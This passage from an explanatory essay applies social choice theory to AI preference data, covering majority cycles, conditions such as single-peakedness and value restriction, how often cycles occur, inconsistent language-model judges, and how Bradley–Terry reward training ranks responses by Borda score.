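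If only one of them had swapped, the cycle would have survived, with A beating B by 7 to 6. A single dissenter can create a cycle in a much larger group too. Suppose 500 annotators rank A, B, C, another 500 rank B, C, A, and one ranks C, A, B. Then A beats B by 501 to 500, B beats C by 1,000 to 1, and C beats A by 501 to 500. So no share of single-peaked annotators below 100% guarantees that there is no cycle. The example depends on the two large groups being almost equal in size. If 600 ranked A, B, C and 400 ranked B, C, A, the dissenter would not create a cycle.

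### How many rankings the condition allows

On a fixed axis with m alternatives, 2^(m−1) rankings are single-peaked. The alternative ranked last must be at one end of the axis. Once it is removed, the alternative ranked next-to-last must be at one end of what remains, and so on until one alternative is left. That makes m − 1 choices with two options each.

With three alternatives, 4 of the 6 possible rankings are single-peaked on a given axis. With ten, only 512 of 3,628,800 are, or about one in 7,000, and every voter's ranking has to be among them. So it isn't surprising that real elections are almost never single-peaked, as *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) reports. Markström, Riis and Zhou point out in *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) that one should expect some outliers even where most people vote on a left-right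 axis.

### Other patterns that prevent cycles

Kenneth Arrow noticed that cycles are ruled out if every set of three alternatives contains one that no voter ranks last among the three. The axis can then differ from one set of three to another. For example, the rankings a, b, c, d and d, b, c, a meet Arrow's condition but do not fit on a single axis. The alternatives a and d would have to be at the ends, because each is ranked last by one voter, and with b and c in either order between them, one voter's preferences would fall and then rise along the axis. Markström and colleagues counted the structurally different lists of rankings that satisfy Arrow's condition and cannot be extended without breaking it. For nine alternatives they found 1,066,496, one of which is Black's.

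**Value restriction.** Amartya Sen relaxed the condition further in 1966. A profile is *value-restricted* if every set of three alternatives contains one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last.

Suppose nobody thinks a half answer is the best response to the medicines question. Six annotators rank A, B, C, five rank C, A, B and two rank C, B, A. Each response comes last for somebody, so the profile is not single-peaked. But B never comes first, and the majorities produce the order C, A, B.

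The proof again relies on overlapping majorities. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, then some voter belongs to the first two majorities and so ranks x, y, z. Likewise, another voter ranks y, z, x, and a third ranks z, x, y. Each alternative is then ranked first by one of these voters, second by another and third by the other, which value restriction forbids. Among the thirteen annotators, eight prefer A to B and eleven prefer B to C, so at least six must hold both preferences, and exactly six of them do.

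All-or-nothing tastes therefore don't produce a cycle if everybody has them. The thirteen annotators' majorities cycle because some see the half answer as a compromise and others see it as the worst of both worlds. Elkind and colleagues describe a similar mixture when people along a road vote on where to build a facility that some want nearby and others want far away. Such preferences are single-peaked on a circle made by joining the two ends of the axis. Preferences that are single-peaked on a circle can produce any pattern of majority wins.

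**Single-crossing preferences.** This condition orders the voters instead of the alternatives. A profile is *single-crossing* if the voters can be ordered so that, for each pair of alternatives, the preference between them switches at most once along that order. Elkind and colleagues give the example of voters choosing a tax rate. If someone prefers a higher rate to a lower one, everyone who earns less plausibly does too.

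Annotators might line up in a similar way by how much they worry about misuse. Suppose the least worried ranks A, B, C, the next ranks C, A, B, and the most worried ranks C, B, A. Moving from the least to the most worried, each pair of responses switches order only once. These preferences are not single-peaked, since each response comes last for someone, but the majority order is C, A, B, the same as the middle annotator's ranking. With an odd number of voters, the majority order always matches the middle voter's ranking if each pair switches at most once. If the middle voter prefers x to y, everyone on at least one side must agree, and together they form a majority.

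Ken-Ichi Inada introduced *group separability* in the 1960s. A profile is group-separable if every set of two or more alternatives can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks one whole group above the other. Voters can disagree about which group is better.

The full and half answers could form one group and the refusal the other. Annotators would first decide whether the model should answer, then how fully. They could rank the responses A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B; or C, B, A, but nobody could put the refusal between the two answers. One majority vote settles whether to answer and another settles how fully, so the majority results cannot form a cycle. The five annotators who rank B, C, A break this pattern because they prefer a half answer to a refusal and a refusal to a full answer.

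Elkind and colleagues give the largest number of different rankings a profile can contain under each condition. The figures for small numbers of alternatives are below.

| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-crossing | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Value-restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 45 |

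Even value restriction, the most permissive of the four, leaves out most rankings once there are more than a few alternatives.

Each condition prevents cycles among an odd number of voters, but a profile can violate all of them and still have no cycle. For instance, the cycle among the thirteen annotators disappears if one of the two who rank C, A, B switches to A, C, B. The profile still contains the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so it isn't value-restricted and therefore can't be single-peaked, single-crossing or group-separable.

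Value restriction is the weakest condition that rules out cycles when each voter may independently hold any ranking from a fixed list. If the list allows a profile that breaks value restriction, some distribution of voters over the list produces a cycle. A developer who already has everyone's full rankings can check for cycles by counting the majorities, so conditions like this are more useful for judging whether cycles could appear on a panel that hasn't voted yet.

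A developer who needs only one good response can use a condition that guarantees a Condorcet winner without ruling out every cycle. Suppose every annotator ranks a standard answer first or second. If more than half of an odd panel rank some other response first, that response is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise the standard answer is the Condorcet winner, because only annotators who rank a rival first prefer that rival to the standard answer. Elkind and colleagues present this as a special case of preferences that are single-peaked on a tree, which always yield a Condorcet winner. The other responses can still form a cycle among themselves.

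### Why annotators may not share an axis

For some prompts, a shared axis is plausible. Annotators might each have a preferred length for a summary or reading level for an explanation. Conitzer thinks single-peakedness fits numerical choices, such as the size of a budget, better than it fits elections, where the left-right spectrum only approximates what voters care about. The axis can also differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators compare responses to one prompt at a time.

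For other prompts, the middle option isn't a good compromise. Someone who asks for a computer program may want either a complete program or a plain statement that the model can't write it, and find a half-finished program worse than both. If another user would be glad to finish the program themselves, the two may disagree about whether the half-finished program is a compromise.

Responses also differ in several ways at once, such as helpfulness, potential harm and tone. Stanford discusses when a developer could deal with such criteria one at a time. Preferences are *separable* if whether a person wants a given feature doesn't depend on which other features are present. But a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk, so annotators' preferences about helpfulness and harm often aren't separable.

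Even if annotators share an axis, the developer may not know what it is. *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty* (Narayanan, 2021) gives the example of a legislature that sets up a funding committee without knowing which concern its members will settle on. Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses complete rankings to find an axis, if there is one, in time proportional to the number of voters multiplied by the number of alternatives. But annotators who each compare only a few pairs don't provide complete rankings.

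A developer could instead impose an axis, for example by giving annotators a slider that runs from a full answer to a refusal. Conitzer observes that requiring single-peaked reports would prevent cycles but also force some people to misstate their preferences, and he calls the merits debatable. In the medicines question, the two annotators who dislike half answers would have to set the slider to refusal, and the developer would read their ranking as C, B, A. The half answer would then win, partly because of votes from these two annotators, who think it is the worst response.

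### Majority rule in two dimensions

Suppose three annotators judge responses by detail and warmth of tone, with the model's usual response at (0, 0). Annotator 1 likes the usual response best. Annotator 2's ideal response is more detailed, at (6, 0), and annotator 3's is warmer, at (0, 6). Of any two responses, each annotator prefers the one closer to their ideal. The table gives the squared distances from each ideal to three responses.

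| Annotator and ideal | X at (0, 2) | Y at (4, 0) | Z at (2, 4) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at (0, 0) | 4 | 16 | 20 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 at (6, 0) | 40 | 4 | 32 | Y, Z, X |
| 3 at (0, 6) | 16 | 52 | 8 | Z, X, Y |

Three annotators prefer response X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. But if the responses differed only in how detailed they were, or only in tone, every annotator's preferences would be single-peaked.

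Voting on each quality separately doesn't help. The median preference is for no extra detail and no extra warmth, so the vote selects the usual response at (0, 0). But annotators 2 and 3 would both prefer a response at (3, 3), because its squared distance from each of their ideals is 18, compared with 36 for the usual response.

If every combination of detail and warmth is available, every response loses to some other response in a majority vote. If a response isn't on the straight line between two annotators' ideals, the nearest point on that line is closer to both ideals, so both annotators prefer it. An unbeaten response would therefore have to lie on all three sides of the triangle formed by the ideals, and no point does. If the three ideals were on one line instead, the middle one would win, as in Black's theorem.

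Charles Plott worked out the general condition in 1967. When preferences depend on distance and an odd number of voters all have different ideals, a Condorcet winner must be one voter's ideal, and the other voters' ideals must pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. Moving one of these paired ideals slightly off its line usually destroys the balance. The *core* is the set of positions that no majority wants to replace. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026) notes that an odd group rarely has a core, and that when it does, the core normally consists of a single Condorcet winner. *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters* (2022) shows that for even groups, a lone core position away from the edge of the space generally fails to beat at least one rival.

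Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when there is no Condorcet winner and preferences depend on distance, a chain of majority votes can lead from any position to any other. With the three annotators, four such votes can lead to a very bad result.

| Current response | Challenger | Annotators who prefer the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 2 and 3 |
| (4, 4) | (4, −3) | 1 and 2 |
| (4, −3) | (−3, −3) | 1 and 3 |
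| (−3, −3) | (8, 8) | 2 and 3 |

All three annotators prefer the first response, at (1, 1), to the last one, at (8, 8). A developer who kept replacing a model's style with whatever won the latest majority vote could therefore end up with a style that everyone likes less than the original.

McKelvey's theorem shows that such a chain exists, but ordinary testing may never find the challengers needed to build it. Both theorems also assume that every position is available. Annotators usually compare only a few responses, and those may well include a Condorcet winner, just as X would win if Z weren't available.

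Black's theorem does not extend to single-peakedness defined on several axes at once, because this condition excludes too few profiles to prevent cycles. Under this definition, a response lies between two others only if it does so on every axis, and no annotator may rank it below both. Elkind and colleagues show that with two well-chosen axes, every possible profile of four alternatives meets the condition, and with three axes, so does every profile of up to sixteen. The InstructGPT contractors ranked at most nine responses at a time, so three axes could accommodate any rankings they gave, including ones that produce cycles.

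### Can discussion produce a shared axis?

People who discuss a question may come to see it in the same terms even if they still disagree about the answer. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with data from nine Deliberative Polls. In each poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material and spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Participants answer the same questions before and after this process. Across the polls, they ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, including electricity policy in Texas, the British monarchy and a proposal to make Australia a republic.

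The researchers give an example from energy policy. Participants may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, that natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and that wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They can then place the three options on one axis from low cost to low pollution, even if they prefer different ends.

To measure the effect, the researchers scored each profile by the largest share of people whose rankings fit any one axis. A score of 1 means the profile is single-peaked. With three options and no ties in individual rankings, the score cannot fall below 2/3, because each ranking fits two of the three possible axes. The minimum is 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five. The thirteen annotators would score 11/13, or about 0.85.

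The average score rose by 0.101 across the thirteen issues. The results fitted the researchers' expectation that gains would be smaller on prominent issues that people had already discussed in everyday life.

| Prominence of the issue | Number of issues | Average score before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

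Issues with more options have a lower minimum score, so their scores have more room to rise, but the researchers found the same pattern after adjusting for this.

Their explanation for the prominent issues is less convincing. They suggest that earlier public debate had already brought people's preferences close to single-peakedness. But all three issues had three options, so the minimum was about 0.667, and the average of 0.751 was not far above it. The average could have risen a lot, but it did not rise.

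The gains did not come from people moving towards the same answer. Agreement, measured by how concentrated people's first choices were, rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. Participants who knew more at the end of the weekend had larger gains, averaging 0.147 compared with 0.052 for those who knew less. This suggests that learning played a part, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

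By a conventional test, the change in score would be significant on nine of the thirteen issues, but the researchers warn that such tests are only a rough guide, partly because the best-fitting axis can change between the two surveys. In a small experiment within the New Haven poll, half the participants discussed the local airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. Comparing the two groups suggested that most of the increase in score came from the discussions themselves.

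Stanford lists discussion before labelling as a possible way to reduce noise in annotators' judgements. If the polling results carry over, it could also make cycles less likely. This is a guess, because spending a weekend on one public issue is very different from comparing chatbot responses to many prompts. Discussion could also remove a cycle but lose a warning that would have been useful to the developer. The two annotators who object to half answers have a serious argument about safety, and the other eleven might talk them into treating the half answer as a compromise.

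## How often majority cycles occur

How often majority cycles occur depends on the number of annotators, the number of responses they rank and how similar their rankings are. Cycles can be rare or almost certain in a probability model, depending on its assumptions about these three factors.

### Cycles among random rankings

The usual starting point is *impartial culture*, the assumption that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three voters ranking three alternatives can then produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles.

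In one of the two possible cycles, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of these three comparisons. Each comparison needs the support of two of the three voters, for a total of six agreements, so every voter must agree with exactly two comparisons and each must reject a different one. The three voters must therefore hold the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, one each. These rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways, and the opposite cycle can also occur in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, contain a cycle.

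The chance of a majority cycle grows slowly with the number of voters, from 6.9% for five voters to 8.1% for thirteen, and approaches a limit of 8.8%.

The limit comes from working out how often A beats both B and C. A voter who ranks A first helps it against both rivals, and a voter who ranks A last hurts it against both. Only voters who rank A in the middle help it against one rival and hurt it against the other. A's two majority margins therefore have a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. With many voters the margins follow a normal distribution, and the chance that both are positive is

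1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

B and C each have the same chance as A of beating both rivals, and only one alternative can do so in any profile. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists is therefore 3 × 0.304, or about 91.2%. The other 8.8% of profiles contain a cycle.

With more alternatives, there are more sets of three that could form a cycle. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses at a time, and nine responses contain 84 sets of three. Under impartial culture with many voters, about seven of those sets would form a cycle on average.

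With four alternatives and many voters, about 17.5% of profiles have no Condorcet winner. A larger share contain a cycle, because the three alternatives that lose to a Condorcet winner can form a cycle among themselves.

The frequency of cycles also depends on what one treats as random. Liu and colleagues simulated populations by drawing the shares of the six possible rankings at random, with every division equally likely, and found a cycle in about 6% of them. The exact value is 1/16, or 6.25%, which is lower than under impartial culture because one or two rankings often make up most of the population.

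### Many responses and few annotators

Impartial culture treats all responses as equally good, which is unrealistic. Liu and colleagues therefore also use the *Luce model*, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The model is the same as impartial culture when all the weights are equal. If A has weight 2 and B and C each have weight 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, while C, B, A has probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12.

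Suppose at least three annotators independently rank n responses in this way, and all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers. Liu and colleagues prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the weights. As the number of responses grows, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially.

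Dividing the responses into separate groups of three gives a lower bound on the probability of a majority cycle. Under impartial culture with an odd number of annotators, each group has at least a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the other groups. With n responses, the chance that no group forms a cycle is therefore at most (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of a cycle is thus at least 43% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300. The true probabilities are higher because this bound ignores cycles among responses from different groups.

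A cycle somewhere among 300 responses need not affect the best one, so Liu and colleagues also study the chance that a Condorcet winner exists. With m annotators, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of annotators, rounded up. The power is −1/2 for three annotators and −6/7 for thirteen. If the number of responses grows a hundredfold, a Condorcet winner becomes about ten times less likely with three annotators and about fifty times less likely with thirteen. Lisa Sauermann had found the same rate in 2022 for odd panels under impartial culture. The new result extends it to unequal weights.

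The case of three annotators shows where the power of n comes from. A response is the Condorcet winner if no rival ranks above it on two or more of the three lists. Suppose k rivals rank above it on each list. Any two of these groups share about k²/n rivals by chance, so they probably have none in common only if k is at most about √n. The response must therefore be among roughly the top √n on all three lists, which has a probability of about (1/√n)³, or n^(−3/2). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that there is one is about n × n^(−3/2), or n^(−1/2).

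Even a strong favourite will lose to some rival if there are enough of them. Suppose one response has ten times the weight of every other. Each annotator prefers it to a given rival with probability 10/11, and a majority of a three-annotator panel prefers the rival only 2.3% of the time. But among 1,000 rivals, an average of about 23 will beat the favourite.

The majority cycles in the Luce model come from using a small panel of annotators. In the population the annotators come from, the probability of ranking x above y is weight(x) / (weight(x) + weight(y)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each reward equal to the logarithm of the weight, so the population has no majority cycles and a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent its preferences exactly. Liu and colleagues go too far, then, when they conclude that reward models can't accurately capture human preferences with high probability,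 and that models trained with RLHF will therefore fail to represent those preferences well.

The panel's majorities form cycles because small panels often get close comparisons wrong. If 55% of the population prefers x to y, a random panel of three has a majority for y 43% of the time. That falls to 36% for a panel of thirteen, about 16% for 101 people and less than 0.1% for 1,001. With enough responses, some weights must be very close, so even a large panel will misjudge some pairs. Under impartial culture, every pair is exactly tied in the population, so a larger panel never helps.

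The theorems show that a developer shouldn't expect a few annotators to produce a consistent majority order over hundreds of responses. But they don't show that the public's preferences are cyclic, and they assume that every ranking is possible, which is false if preferences are single-peaked.

### Why cycles are rare in large elections

Real voters produce fewer cycles than impartial culture predicts, at least in large groups. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann took three candidates at a time from ranked ballots in elections run by Britain's Electoral Reform Society. They found cycles in 0.7% of 883 three-candidate sets, each with at least 350 voters. The rate was 0.4% when they did the same with American election surveys.

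A 2014 review by Adrian Van Deemen gives a higher figure. It covered 37 studies of 265 elections, 25 of which (9.4%) had no Condorcet winner. This is probably an overestimate, since researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a paradox. Cycles do sometimes appear in large groups. Liu and colleagues point to work by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found one in a survey of Danish voters' preferences for prime minister.

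Small groups are more like groups of AI annotators. Andrew Myers, who runs a free online voting service at Cornell University, examined more than 10,000 of its non-political polls. About 17% of polls with at least ten voters had no Condorcet winner, compared with 2.1% of those with at least 100 voters and 1.2% of those with at least 300. The larger polls may have covered different subjects, but we would expect this pattern if many of the cycles in small polls came from close comparisons that a larger group would settle.

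The other common explanation is that voters' rankings resemble each other. Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, call impartial culture "highly unrealistic", although researchers often use it as a baseline. They describe three alternatives that build in some similarity between voters:

- In the Mallows model, votes scatter around one central ranking. With enough voters, the majorities follow that ranking and there is no cycle.
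- In the urn model, a ranking that one voter has used becomes more likely for the next voter. If each vote adds one extra copy of its ranking to the urn, the chance of a cycle among three alternatives approaches 1/16 instead of 8.8%.
- In the Euclidean model, voters and candidates are points in space, and voters prefer nearby candidates. This rules out cycles on a line but not in two or more dimensions.

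Many studies of voting rules never compare these models with real votes. Szufa and colleagues cite a review of more than 160 papers with voting experiments from three AI conferences between 2009 and 2023. Nearly two-thirds of the papers used only artificial votes. The available data from real elections often cover only three or four candidates, so they provide little evidence about preferences over hundreds of chatbot responses.

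We therefore can't apply the low cycle rates from elections to AI training. An election normally has many voters and few candidates, while a preference dataset has many possible responses and few people judging each one. Even if annotators' preferences resembled those of voters, small panels would produce more cycles than national elections do.

### What preference datasets can show

Published counts of majority cycles among human annotators of chatbot responses are scarce, partly because of how developers collect data. Observing a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt, with several annotators comparing each pair. A dataset with two responses per prompt can't contain a cycle. Nor can a single annotator's ranking of nine responses, because one ranking is always consistent.

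If different people judge each pair, chance produces more cycles than in the voting models above. When the annotators have no real preference, each of the three majorities is an independent coin flip, and two of the eight possible results are cycles, a rate of 25%. The rate is lower under impartial culture because the same voters rank all three alternatives, which makes the comparisons correlated. A developer who found cycles in 15% of triples would need to know how the annotators were assigned to judge whether that rate was high.

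Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, avoid counting cycles directly. They measure how far the pooled choices are from anything a reward model could fit. (They also describe the theorem of Liu and colleagues as showing that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. It is the number of responses that has to grow.)

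Their *cycle sum* goes round three responses and adds up the log odds that an annotator prefers each one to the next:

log odds(A over B) + log odds(B over C) + log odds(C over A).

Under the Bradley–Terry model this sum is always zero, because each log odds is the difference between two rewards, and the rewards cancel when added around the cycle. For the thirteen annotators who judged the medicines question, the sum is 0.470 + 1.705 + 0.154 = 2.329.

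Every majority cycle has a nonzero cycle sum, because the sum's three terms have the same sign. But the sum can also be nonzero without a cycle. In the variant where one annotator changes sides, the cycle disappears but the sum is still 2.02.

Dong and colleagues use the cycle sum to put a lower limit on a reward model's error. Reward models usually turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and then calculate the reward from that list. The paper splits the model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts the choices than a perfect predictor would, into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from responses that the embedding can't tell apart. The *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no single reward can fit, even when the model can distinguish the responses. It satisfies

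agreement cost ≥ (1/18) × average of κ × (cycle sum)².

The average is over three responses drawn at random. For each pair, the share of annotators on one side is multiplied by the share on the other, and κ is the smallest of the three products. In the medicines example, κ is 11/13 × 2/13, or 0.130, and the right-hand side is 0.039 when the three responses are all different. Random draws can pick the same response twice, which makes the cycle sum zero, so the average over all draws is about 0.009. Random guessing would give a total loss of 0.69. A majority cycle therefore guarantees some error, but the amount can be very small.

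The bound also requires that the difference between two responses' rewards be no larger than the log odds of the annotators' choice between them, a condition Dong and colleagues call mild. For a 7 to 6 split, the two rewards can differ by at most 0.154. A reward model that can't match all three comparisons may have to exceed this limit. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the thirteen annotators does exceed it, so the bound as stated doesn't cover that fit.

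The tradeoff in the paper's title arises because a more detailed embedding reduces the embedding loss but can reveal a cycle, which increases the agreement cost. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, two-thirds prefer y₂ to y₃ and two-thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. If the embedding gives y₁ and y₃ the same numbers, the reward model must score them equally, so it predicts an even split where the real one is two to one. If the embedding separates all three responses, the cycle sum is 3 log 2 and the reward model can't fit all three comparisons.

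Dong and colleagues tested this on artificial data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. The agreement cost rose as the embeddings became more detailed, as predicted. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, and they conclude that the most detailed embedding may not be the best.

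That conclusion is doubtful. Their theory assumes that each embedding keeps all the distinctions made by the previous one. A reward model with a more detailed embedding can therefore still give the same rewards as before, so its lowest possible total loss can't go up. If the measured loss rises, the cause must be something else, such as incomplete fitting or a restriction on the rewards.

The experiments don't show how common cycles are either. They measure losses, which include departures from Bradley–Terry that involve no cycle, and only MT-Bench contains chatbot answers. The most useful figure for a developer would be the share of triples that form a majority cycle when enough annotators judge every pair to rule out chance, but we still don't have it.

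### Judges that contradict themselves

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare responses. A single language-model judge can produce a cycle by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A person who compares one pair at a time can do the same, but one who submits a ranking cannot. A cycle from one judge means that its answers don't form a ranking, whereas a majority cycle among people with consistent rankings comes from disagreement between them.

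*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in decisions about who should get help first. The study used records of people seeking housing in St. Louis and of emergency-room patients. Three small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, compared two cases at a time.

The *coefficient of consistency*, ζ, is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cyclic triples to the largest number possible. For a long list of items it is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that form a cycle. A perfectly consistent judge scores 1. A judge with cycles in 5% of triples scores about 0.8, and one that flips a coin for every pair scores close to 0.

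The researchers ran the whole procedure twice and compared ζ with how similar the two final rankings were. On all four datasets, Llama-3-8B had the best ζ and Qwen2.5-7B had the most stable rankings, but Qwen2.5-7B also had the worst ζ on three of the four. A model can make the same contradictory judgements every time, and the aggregation rule will then turn the resulting cycles into the same ranking. So getting the same ranking twice doesn't show that the underlying judgements are consistent.

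Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of items, n, grew. They contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model whose items have evenly spaced rewards, where the share falls in proportion to 1/n². But they varied n by taking random subsets of the same comparisons. On average, a random subset has the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, so the share would stay roughly constant for any judge, and the result isn't evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

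Near-ties are one likely source of inconsistency. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four language models pairs of responses that followed the user's formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. The models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, although ties were allowed, but gave both responses the same score 85% to 93% of the time when scoring each separately. A judge that picks a winner between equally good responses must choose by chance or by something irrelevant, and either can lead to cycles.

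Scores given to each response separately can't form a cycle, and they were also harder to manipulate. On MT-Bench, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This changed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons and 9% of comparisons based on scores. But a seven-point scale may hide real differences in quality, so fewer contradictions don't necessarily mean better judgements.

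Chance doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs from lists of 50 items. Two tasks had right answers and asked which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit.

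The researchers tested for a weaker failure than a cycle. Suppose a judge picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If the judge has one underlying ranking with random noise of the same kind on every item, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. A rate of 65% breaks this rule, called *strong stochastic transitivity*, although A still beats both B and C. The models broke the rule more than such noise could explain, even when the researchers held the question's wording and the order of the options fixed.

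Some of the violations were full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may behave as if it switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. Its combined answers can then form a cycle for the same reason that a group's votes can. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted the models' choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking. They acknowledge that linked errors across comparisons could produce a similar pattern, and they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

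Even if the mixture explanation is right, the separate rankings need not represent different values. In the city task, 5.7% of all triples broke the rule for DeepSeek-R1 14B, but 13.8% of those involving Denver did. Denver was third by size in two of the fitted rankings and 41st in the main one. These rankings differ on a matter of fact, so a developer who treated them as conflicting opinions and sought a fair compromise would be averaging factual errors.

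## What reward-model training does with conflicting preferences

When annotators disagree, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by *Borda score*, provided it can give each response any reward. A response's Borda score is the average share of annotators who prefer it to another response drawn from the comparison set. The loss produces this ranking even if the developer never chose the Borda rule, and the ranking has several of the rule's known weaknesses.

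### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

Take several responses to one prompt, and suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. Let P(y over z) be the share who prefer y to z, and let σ be the logistic function. Each pair adds this amount to the training loss:

−P(y over z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z over y) × log σ(r(z) − r(y)).

1. Raising r(y) slightly changes this amount at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z), which is the predicted share minus the actual share.
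2. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero across all of y's rivals, since otherwise a small change in r(y) would reduce the loss. The predicted shares for y therefore have the same total as the actual shares.
3. Count y as tied with itself, which adds 1/2 to both totals. The predicted total is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the responses, including y. This function is the same for every response and increases with t. A response with a larger actual total must therefore have a larger reward.

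A response's actual total, before adding the tie, is its Borda score times the number of rivals, so the rewards and the Borda scores rank the responses in the same order.

The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum. If one response wins every comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so no finite reward is best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty on squared rewards. The penalty adds a positive multiple of r(y) to the predicted total. The sum still increases with r(y), so the rewards still rank responses by Borda count.

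The equation in step 2 is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did others later. All of them assumed that the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. A later, more general version allows any pattern of disagreement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

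### What training does with the thirteen annotators

Six of the 13 annotators rank the full answer (A) first, the half answer (B) second and the refusal (C) third. Five rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 14 points, B gets 16 and C gets 9. Training therefore gives B the highest reward, although 8 of the 13 prefer A to B.

If C's reward is 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.53 for A and 0.74 for B.

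| Comparison | Actual share | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 62% | 45% |
| B over C | 85% | 68% |
| C over A | 54% | 37% |

This ranking goes against two of the three majorities, while the order A, B, C would have gone against only the 7 to 6 majority for C over A.

The next training step magnifies the small gap between the half answer and the full answer. If the reference model produces the three responses equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gives the half answer 89% of the time and the full answer 11%, and almost never refuses.

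If the developer leaves C out of the comparison, A beats B by 8 to 5 and its reward is 0.47 higher. With the same β, the policy then favours A over B by about 110 to 1. Training also violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If every annotator moved C to the bottom of their ranking, A would have 21 points and B 18, even though nobody had changed their mind about A and B.

### Conflicts that the data doesn't record

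Criteria can also conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. They studied a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged which response was more helpful and honest in half the comparisons, and which was more harmless in the other half. The reward model's input doesn't include which question the annotator was answering.

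They trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
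| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's 25% reflects a compromise between the two criteria, but nobody specified that compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the result to Borda aggregation, but the theorem doesn't quite cover this case. It assumes that both criteria apply to every pair in the same proportions, whereas each pair in this dataset has only one kind of label. The reward model combines the two criteria only when it generalises from one half of the data to the other.

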